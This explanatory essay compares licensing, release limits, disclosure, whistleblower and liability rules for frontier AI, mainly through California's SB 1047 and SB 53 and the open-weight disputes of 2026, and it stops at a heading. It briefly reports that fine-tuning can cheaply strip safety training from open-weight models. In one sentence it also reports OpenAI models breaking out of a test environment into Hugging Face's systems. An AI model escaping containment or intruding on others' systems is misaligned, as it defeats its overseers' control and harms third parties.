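# Transparency, whistleblower and liability rules for AI: do open-source and digital-rights critics oppose them less than licensing?

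## What are these measures, and who are the open-source critics?

Governments that want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose among several kinds of law. Some stop a developer from building or publishing a model without official consent, or above a certain level of risk. Others let the developer publish but require it to document its safety work, forbid it to punish employees who report dangers, or make it pay for damage. In the United States, the debate over these choices has taken place mostly in state legislatures. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Open-source developers campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act.

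If open-source critics disliked SB 1047 because it limited the release of models, they might support, or at least tolerate, a law without such limits. If they objected to any special regulation of AI models, dropping the limits would do very little to win them over.

### Five kinds of rule

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. A company would send its plans to an agency and wait for approval before starting a training run, much as a drug maker needs a regulator's approval before selling a medicine. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a panel of California's lower house, insisted that SB 1047 created no state licensing regime, and on this definition they were right. But from 2028, the draft they were describing would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor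 before making a large model available, so an opponent who called that a licence was exaggerating only slightly.

A release restriction forbids the release of a model above a stated capability or risk, with or without a licence. SB 1047, the obvious example, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) at a cost of more than $100 million. Under the June 2024 draft, a developer could not offer such a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer judged this risk without needing an official's approval and was accountable for that judgement afterwards.

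Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information or report it to the state, but not to get the state's approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described how this would work under the September 2025 version of SB 53. A developer would have to publish a transparency report by the day it released a model, giving, among other things, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, could serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill set no standard for how good the precautions must be, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it could still release its model.

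Whistleblower protection regulates the employer's conduct, not the model. Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee (someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents) for telling the Attorney General that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. This duty applies whether or not the company publishes its model weights.

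Liability after harm is a duty to pay compensation or penalties once damage has occurred. In the simplest case, an injured person sues the developer, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. SB 1047 combined penalties with duties that applied from before training began (the safety protocol, the tests and the bar on risky releases). If a developer breached these duties, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

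The June 2024 draft of the bill combined a release restriction with audits, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection and penalties. An organisation's opposition to the bill alone therefore does not show which part it could not accept.

### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "open source" more strictly in its glossary, as releasing the essential components, which may include the code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which components are essential. In the fights over state laws, people mostly say "open source" for both.

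With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send in text and receive answers, so the company can record requests, close accounts, add a filter or take the model offline. With an open-weight model, users have their own copies of the weights, which the developer cannot recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible. People can also use and modify these models without the original developer's oversight or control, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

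They can also remove the safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples after the main training. Anyone with the weights can run another round that teaches the opposite. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another in which Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues stripped protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold, but in that case the developer can shut the service down. Casper and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but they do not claim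 that it makes prevention reliable.

Few people on either side deny these facts, but they disagree about what follows from them. Published weights let outside researchers examine and adapt a model, which they cannot do with a closed one. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. That conclusion was about the models of that year. The November 2025 update found the gap between open-weight models and the frontier narrowing, and by July 2026 Casper and colleagues put it at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

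The important difference between these rules is when the developer must perform the duty. An open developer can write and post a transparency report before uploading the weights. It cannot monitor, patch or shut down copies on other people's machines, so a law requiring this would amount to a ban on publishing. Liability falls between these cases, because it is unclear whether the original publisher should pay if a downstream developer, someone who modifies or builds on a model that another party trained, removes the safeguards and a third person then uses the result to do damage. In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2024, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert reported complaints that small developers could not afford to comply with the bill and that publishers of large open models would in some way be liable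 for harm from later derivatives. He thought the liability complaint was much more serious, so we cannot assume that liability is among the rules critics mind less.

### Who the critics are

Lambert also noticed that open models have an odd mix of supporters. By his account, the Federal Trade Commission, China, leading academics and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were all in favour. They have different reasons for their support, so a concession that satisfies one may not matter to another.

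Digital-rights groups defend civil liberties online and do not sell models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in San Francisco, relies largely on individual donations. Oakland Privacy is a volunteer group that grew out of a local campaign against a surveillance centre. Both worry about free expression, surveillance and concentrated power in companies and governments. They care about open models mainly as a check on that power.

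The open-source nonprofits are closer to the technology. Mozilla is a foundation that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a volunteer group on a chat server and became a research institute that trains and publishes its own models. Neither is independent of industry. Mozilla gets most of its money from search deals, mainly with Google, and Hugging Face was an early backer of EleutherAI's institute.

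Hugging Face is one of the companies whose business depends on open models or open code. It runs the main website where developers post and download model weights. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has been part of Microsoft since 2018. Hugging Face also has money from large companies, including Google, Amazon and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which all invested in its 2023 funding round. Nvidia favours open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but it also sells chips to closed developers, so its interests may differ from Hugging Face's.

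The AI Alliance is harder to classify. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 to promote open AI, and its members include universities and start-ups as well as large companies. Its statements reflect the interests of IBM and Meta as well as those of academic laboratories, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

Investors have a more obvious stake. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) owns shares in AI companies, including the French open-weight developer Mistral, and regulation that raises those companies' costs lowers the value of its shares. It could therefore oppose a law that its own open-source companies would find easy to follow, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

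General trade associations also defend open source when it suits their case. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee in 2024 that SB 1047 would impede developers' ability to open-source their models. In 2025 the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta) asked in a joint letter that SB 53 take account of downstream developers and open-source models. In the same letter they complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, as an example of a small firm with a risky model. An open developer with modest revenue would probably not have made that complaint.

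### How to read a registered position

In California, an organisation registers its position on a bill by sending a letter to the committee that is about to hear it. Committee staff then write an analysis that summarises the arguments and ends with a list of names. In 2024 the Assembly privacy committee sorted those names under support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. These lists are the easiest evidence to find on who stood where, but it is also easy to read too much into them.

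The letters are hard to get. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, reported in March that they are public records, but that legislative staff hand them out bill by bill on request. Two bills to put them online had stalled by May without a hearing (CalMatters, 2026). Outsiders therefore depend on what staff write about the letters, and former state senator Jerry Hill told CalMatters that some staff slant their summaries.

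A letter can also arrive too late to be listed. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wants letters by noon a week before the hearing, unless it sets another date. In a CalMatters transcript of a hearing on an unrelated bill, a consumer advocate has to tell senators that allied groups support her side because their letter came too late for the analysis. SB 53's September 2025 hearing came six days after the bill was last amended, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The trade associations did have time, since their joint letter cites the amended text by date. Volunteer groups often can't rewrite a letter in a few days, as a lobby with permanent staff in Sacramento can, so the positions listed for nonprofits probably go out of date first.

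Committees also record positions differently. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition, does not list "support if amended", and keeps an old position on record until the organisation sends a new letter. The Senate Human Services Committee lists neither conditional position and asks for a new letter after any substantial amendment. An organisation could therefore appear in one committee's analysis and be left out of another's without changing its view.

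The length of a list of opponents is also not very informative. The 2024 list for SB 1047 included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade body for people who put barriers around roadworks. The Chamber of Commerce had written on behalf of a coalition.

A group's absence from a committee's list does not show that it accepted the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, the AI Alliance and a16z are all missing from the Assembly privacy committee's list for SB 53, a disclosure law. They are also missing from the same committee's list for SB 1047 in June 2024, yet within weeks of that hearing Lambert was writing about the open-source community rallying against the bill. Some of them may prefer open letters and blog posts to the committee process. Some can rely on other organizations to register opposition. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and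 IBM both belong to the Business Software Alliance, which registered against both bills.

The useful test is whether the same organisation changed its position between a bill that restricts release and one that does not. Oakland Privacy registered as "support if amended" on SB 1047, which restricted release, and as a plain supporter on SB 53, which did not. This is limited evidence, because Oakland Privacy had never registered as an opponent and the list of positions does not include reasons. SB 53 also differed from SB 1047 in more than the type of rule. It capped penalties at $1 million per violation, where SB 1047 had tied them to the cost of the model, and it kept its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An organisation might have softened because the release restriction was gone, or because the bill no longer threatened anyone it cared about. Where an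 organisation explained its position in a letter or public statement, the explanation is better evidence than the label.

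## Why do open-source and digital-rights groups oppose licensing and limits on releasing models?

Open-source and digital-rights groups developed most of their case against permission rules in 2023, when senators were considering a federal licence for AI models. They made much the same case in 2026, when White House officials discussed restricting open-weight models, though the models were far more capable by then.

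### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. According to Inside Privacy (2023), it began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), the licence would cover general-purpose models of the GPT-4 class and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

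Besides the licence, the framework covered legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a statement to one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, wrote that a restrictive licensing regime would disadvantage small firms, start-ups and open-source developers and make a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. He also wrote that good regulation would open up markets and protect people, so he was not against regulation in general.

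Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter from autumn 2023, acknowledged that people can abuse open models but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, sent the Commerce Department a letter urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. The department's NTIA opposed restrictions that summer.

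Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of 2023. Congress never enacted a licensing requirement, and in October 2026 Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Who gains from a permission rule

Applying for a licence costs a small developer about as much as a large one, because both have to write the documents, run the tests that the agency wants and wait for an answer. If this came to $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a company's $100 million model but 50% to the cost of a university group's $4 million model. Someone adapting a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars would give up. The large companies would also know the regulator best, and could press for standards that their own products already met.

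People who favour limits answer that the threshold can be high. Few small firms could have trained a GPT-4-class model in 2023, so requiring a licence only for such models would have spared nearly all of them. That helps people who train small models, but not those who modify large ones, unless the rule also exempts them. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would also have covered high-risk uses, where a small developer could easily need a licence. Digital-rights groups do support some bans on high-risk uses. The EFF and Oakland Privacy have both campaigned to ban government use of face recognition, but such bans restrict what an agency does with a system and still let anyone publish the model.

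The critics also point to who is asking for the rules. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, who wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic, a closed developer and one of the companies Sacks had in mind, denies ever asking for a ban. We can't tell from outside who is right, and the other side has commercial motives too, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. The content of a rule is better evidence of whom it would favour than the motives of the people arguing over it.

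The government's first order against particular models restricted an incumbent. In June 2026 it imposed an export control on two of Anthropic's closed models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both off worldwide. This weakens the claim that official power over models reliably helps the big companies, but it strengthens the objection to government control itself, which civil libertarians care about more. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball, a policy writer, predicts that governments will want control over AI both for real security reasons and to gain power. He sees open weights as insurance, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Regulating only models above a high threshold would not address his concern, since he worries most about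 the strongest models.

### What a developer can promise

A licence normally requires its holder to keep the product to approved uses, monitor it for problems and withdraw it if problems arise. Open developers cannot meet these conditions once they have released a model's weights, so critics regard such a licence as a ban on publishing them.

A law could prevent the release of open models without mentioning them. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down covered systems. If downloaded copies counted as covered systems, an open developer could comply only by not releasing its models.

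Those who favour limits agree that open developers can't control how their models are used after release, and they consider this the best reason for limits. A regulator who wrongly delays a release by three months deprives the public of three months of benefit, but one who wrongly allows it can't recall the weights. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the main open letter of that summer, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

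The fact that a release can't be undone seems to me a strong reason to limit the first open model to reach a dangerous capability. It is a weak reason to limit later models with the same capability, because stopping them achieves little once the first is on thousands of hard drives. So it supports a limit at the frontier, perhaps a temporary one, but not a licence for open models in general.

An open developer can also make promises about a model without vouching for its users. Before release, it can remove the model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what the model can then do. The result would be inexact because people later find new tools and training methods, but the test addresses much of the objection that nobody can certify a model whose future users are unknown.

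### Outside scrutiny

Defenders of open models base their safety argument on open-source software, where many people read the code, some find faults, and the maintainers fix them. They expect the same of open weights, with outside researchers finding a model's faults and working on safeguards.

The best example of open weights helping a defender comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but their security safeguards blocked the requests. It then did the analysis with open models that it could run itself.

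But the comparison with software is imperfect. When someone finds a hole in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a patch and most users install it. An AI developer can also publish a better model, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. The largest models are also too expensive for many people to examine. Talking to Ball, Lambert guessed that running a two-trillion-parameter model might take eighty nodes of H100s, an Nvidia chip, at $100,000 a day. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* puts Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. The expense keeps out many independent researchers, but also many attackers.

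Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, he gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it takes years even when the work goes well. The Hugging Face case isn't relevant to this example because it concerns computer security, where defenders can act within days. Scrutiny probably helps more in some fields than in others, and the evidence doesn't support a general claim in either direction.

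Mozilla and its allies wanted policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. The test is sensible but doesn't always favour release. If the only comparable models are closed ones whose owners monitor users and block accounts, an open version adds the unmonitored access that worries supporters of limits.

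### Moving the work abroad

Anyone can copy model weights across a border. Lambert (July 2026) argued in *6 months to live for open models* that if the United States banned a model and China did not, law-abiding Americans would lose it, while a bad actor could still get it very easily. He concluded that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and thought the world was not close to one.

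Amodei agrees with much of this. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But if an American company has the most capable model, stopping it from releasing the weights does keep that capability off the internet until somebody else catches up. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by a year at most, so the delay would probably last only months. That could help a lot in computer security, where companies need time to patch their systems. It would help less against a biological threat if, as Amodei says, the defence takes years.

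The best open models were already mostly Chinese by the summer of 2026, even though the United States had no licensing requirement or release restrictions. This also weakens the prediction that American rules would drive open development abroad. Lambert and Ball attribute the shift to open models being expensive to train and hard to sell, though new restrictions could make it worse.

Hardware is the obvious target for those who want limits that work across borders. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

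### The dispute of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A week later, at a meeting on the programme, a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company, asked for exemptions for open models based on their capabilities.

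In a warning published on 12 July, Lambert cited reports of White House discussions and said he expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, probably within six months. Kimi K3 came out four days later, with performance close to that of the best American models, and the discussions became more serious. Senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

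The industry's answer was the open letter of 24 July. It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August. Microsoft hosted it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Of the critics in the previous section, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Andreessen Horowitz and Lambert's Interconnects signed. The EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Oakland Privacy did not, nor did the AI Alliance as a body, though its founders IBM and Meta did. These absences don't show disagreement, since the letter came mainly from companies and made arguments about competition and American leadership. It is good evidence of what the industry and the open-source nonprofits wanted, but poor evidence of what digital-rights groups thought.

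Google and OpenAI signed too, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not, and Amodei published his statement three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

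On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for the voluntary reviews. Contrary to Lambert's fears, the framework exempted open-weight models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the text, which the White House did not plan to publish, rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. People familiar with the plan said that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

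*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban and no blacklisting of Chinese open-model companies as of mid-October. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November covered chips and remote access to them, not model weights (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). Lambert's six-month forecast runs until January 2027, but by December it looked wrong, perhaps partly because warnings like his had mobilised the industry. Amodei got some of what he wanted on chips, but the testing scheme was voluntary and left out open models.

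### Testing as an alternative, and the bills in Congress

The signatories of the July letter favoured benchmarks, evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they asked the government for computing power and shared training resources. They did not offer to accept a new legal duty, such as testing models or publishing the results, in exchange for the freedom to publish models.

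OpenAI, one of the signatories, went much further on its own in September. It asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because OpenAI's business is mostly closed models, its request is weak evidence of what Mozilla or EleutherAI would accept.

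The effect of a testing requirement depends on what happens when a model fails. If the developer must publish the results but may still release the model, testing is a disclosure duty, which an open developer can meet. If the model has to pass, testing is a release restriction, and if an official decides whether it has passed, it is in effect a licence. Amodei's statement leaves open which of these would apply. The Just Security article suggests making market access conditional on passing, for Chinese open-weight models as well as others, which would be a release restriction. Surman's objection about gatekeepers would apply to that proposal almost unchanged.

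Congress had bills of both kinds in late 2026. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI developers, government auditors to test their products, and a power for the government to block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to become law, since Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. The Kill Switch Act, still a proposal in October, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

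Other bills would affect open models through government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon refuse a list of Chinese models and anything substantially derived from them, including by fine-tuning. An American could still publish a modified version of a Chinese open model, but could not sell it to the Pentagon. Zhou reported that neither had become law by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

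The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of 23 July, is the main federal alternative built on disclosure. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. He did not mention open-source groups. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and at the start of December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it to widen incident reporting and add audit duties, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

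## What did they object to in California's SB 1047?

The 2023 federal licensing proposal was only a framework, so its critics argued mostly against the idea of licensing. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, contained specific provisions, and the groups that responded to it had to say which ones they objected to.

Legislators amended the bill ten times before it passed, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, so the three main letters were about three different versions. The EFF sent its letter in March 2024. The AI Alliance's statement is undated, but it was probably written between April and June, because it mentions Llama 3, which Meta released that April, and an exemption that an Assembly committee removed in June. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent a joint letter on 8 August, a week before the last major changes.

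### What was in the bill

Most of the bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models", those above set thresholds of computing power and cost. Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, the conditions for shutting the model down and the senior staff responsible, and it had to be technically able to carry out that shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and hold the model back if the remaining risk was unreasonable. After release, a senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the company had to report safety incidents.

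The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Under the June draft described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these duties applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which could train a covered model in about twelve days at full speed. If a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and IP addresses. It had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the state on request, and be able to shut off the machines.

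The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported breaches to the Attorney General. A new Frontier Model Division would receive the certificates and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold. The bill required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models, and it planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

### Promises about other people's conduct

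The March draft exempted developers from most of these duties if they made a "positive safety determination". Before training, the developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Later drafts called this a "limited duty exemption".

The EFF (2024) wrote in its letter that risk assessment is "good practice and should be standard". It objected to criminal penalties for developers whose predictions turned out wrong, arguing that developers cannot control what people do with a model after release. This objection was somewhat overstated, because perjury normally means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would probably not have been a crime. The draft also excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training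 and stopped using the model. The EFF answered that problems might take longer to appear, which seems right.

The EFF also complained that the bill left key terms undefined, such as the "unsafe behavior" that counted as a safety incident. To show how hard it is to define a safe model, it cited an example from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a bad link, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The example fits the harms in the bill less well, because instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous in themselves and a developer can test whether a model gives them.

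In August, Mozilla (2024) and its co-signers similarly wrote that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. This objection was easy to answer in March, when the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. In June, the Assembly committee replaced that test with a narrower exception for harm from publicly accessible information. Its staff worried that the test would excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since a person with a knife could do the same. The change made the word-processor complaint much stronger, because a developer might now have to answer for "enabling" a crime that the criminal could have committed nearly as easily without the model. The removed test was close to the marginal-risk test that Mozilla and its allies had wanted since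 2023.

The three August signatories also wanted to know what "reasonable assurance" meant. The bill described it only as less than full or practical certainty.

The committee's own staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could give guarantees about modified versions of its model. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model, the original developer remained responsible for the result. Working from leaked and possibly unreliable figures, the staff put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of that training. The remedy they proposed, however, was to let the Frontier Model Division change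 the thresholds from 2027.

### Shutdown and the exemption

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* focused on the shutdown duty. As the Alliance read it, a developer would have to be able to halt its model and every derivative, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. The early June text was narrower. It covered only machines controlled by the developer or a cluster operator, and it had an exception for some licences, which the California Chamber of Commerce called too difficult to interpret. The Alliance still had reason to worry, because a copy that a stranger ran on a rented cloud machine could arguably have counted.

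The committee then limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" about downloaded models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made the same limit explicit for the original model. Of the open-source objections, this was the one that legislators most clearly understood and fixed.

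The Alliance's other main complaint was about the limited duty exemption. The Alliance pointed out that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, and that the model had to stay harmless even after outside experts had modified it. It thought almost no model could pass, and asked the legislature to make the exemption achievable. The committee's staff agreed that it made little sense to judge a model before it existed, but they also thought it made little sense to exempt any model of that size, so they abolished the exemption. Wiener accepted this at the June hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. After June, every covered model had the full set of duties.

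The Alliance also asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill, and for duties limited to what a developer could control. The final bill limited the shutdown duty in this way, but it still required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives controlled by other people did not cause a critical harm.

### Customer records and thresholds

Of the three letters, only the EFF's included an objection to the checks on customers of computing clusters. The EFF feared that officials could demand the records, or a shutdown, without clear limits, and so gain control over models that people were using lawfully. This civil-liberties objection would apply equally to closed models. Few private individuals would have been in the records, since they covered only customers using enough computing for a covered model. The final bill still required operators to keep records for seven years, but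 let them ask a company for corporate contact details instead of an individual's.

Mozilla and its co-signers objected to the Frontier Model Division's power to decide which models the law covered. They predicted that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon pass the computing threshold. This was unlikely to bring many new models under the law, because the Division could not change the separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Their objection was stronger for fine-tuned models, because the June text set no minimum cost for them. From 2027 the Division could in principle have lowered the threshold until it covered fairly small projects.

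They also wanted a broader legal definition of open-source models that included models released with some restrictions on use. The final bill dropped the definition.

### What the letters left alone

The table sorts the objections by provision. "Not mentioned" means only that the letter has nothing specific about it.

| Provision | EFF, March | AI Alliance, spring | Mozilla and co-signers, August |
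|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and safety protocol | Approved of the assessment; objected to vague terms | Objected to judging a model before training | Objected to "reasonable assurance" and the tests meant to show it |
| Responsibility for what users do | Objected | Objected | Objected |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shutdown | Objected to cluster operators' powers | Objected | Not mentioned |
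| Certification | Objected to criminal penalties | Not mentioned | Objected to certifying outcomes |
| Incident reports | Objected to the definition of an incident | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Customer checks | Objected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Model thresholds | Not mentioned | Objected to undefined benchmarks | Objected to the agency's discretion |
| Independent audits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
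| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CalCompute | Wanted the bill to focus on it | Not mentioned | Praised |

No letter directly attacks the ban on release, which is surprising given how much of the public argument was about it. The groups instead questioned whether developers could judge if a release was an unreasonable risk, which the ban required them to do. A developer cannot make that judgement without knowing what strangers will do with the model, so the objection to making developers responsible for their users was in effect an objection to the ban as well.

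Silence about audits is weak evidence that a group had no objection to them. The committee made audits compulsory only in June, after the EFF and probably the Alliance had written their letters. Whistleblower protection was already in the March draft, so all three groups could have objected to it in their letters. It would not have stopped anyone publishing weights, and the groups probably did not oppose it, but none of them said they supported it.

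The EFF's proposed amendment makes it harder to tell what the group thought of the provisions it didn't mention. The EFF asked legislators to refocus the whole bill on CalCompute, which it hoped would counterbalance private companies. Taken literally, that would have removed the whistleblower protection and the safety protocols along with the perjury provision and the customer checks.

### The June register

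On 18 June the Assembly privacy committee listed 39 supporters of the bill, 19 opponents and two organisations opposed unless amended. Only the EFF and Oakland Privacy were listed as "support if amended". Many of the supporters were AI-safety groups and small technology firms, and most of the opponents were trade associations. Going by the list alone, the digital-rights groups supported the bill with reservations.

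The label is misleading for the EFF, whose position was in practice closer to opposition. The EFF wrote in its letter that it could not support the bill as written, and the amendment it wanted would have removed nearly all of the original. Staff also carried this position through several rounds of amendments, although the letter was about the March text.

The register is also seven weeks older than the letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Legislative staff wrote four more floor analyses between 21 August and 10 October, so the June list may not be final.

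### The August amendments

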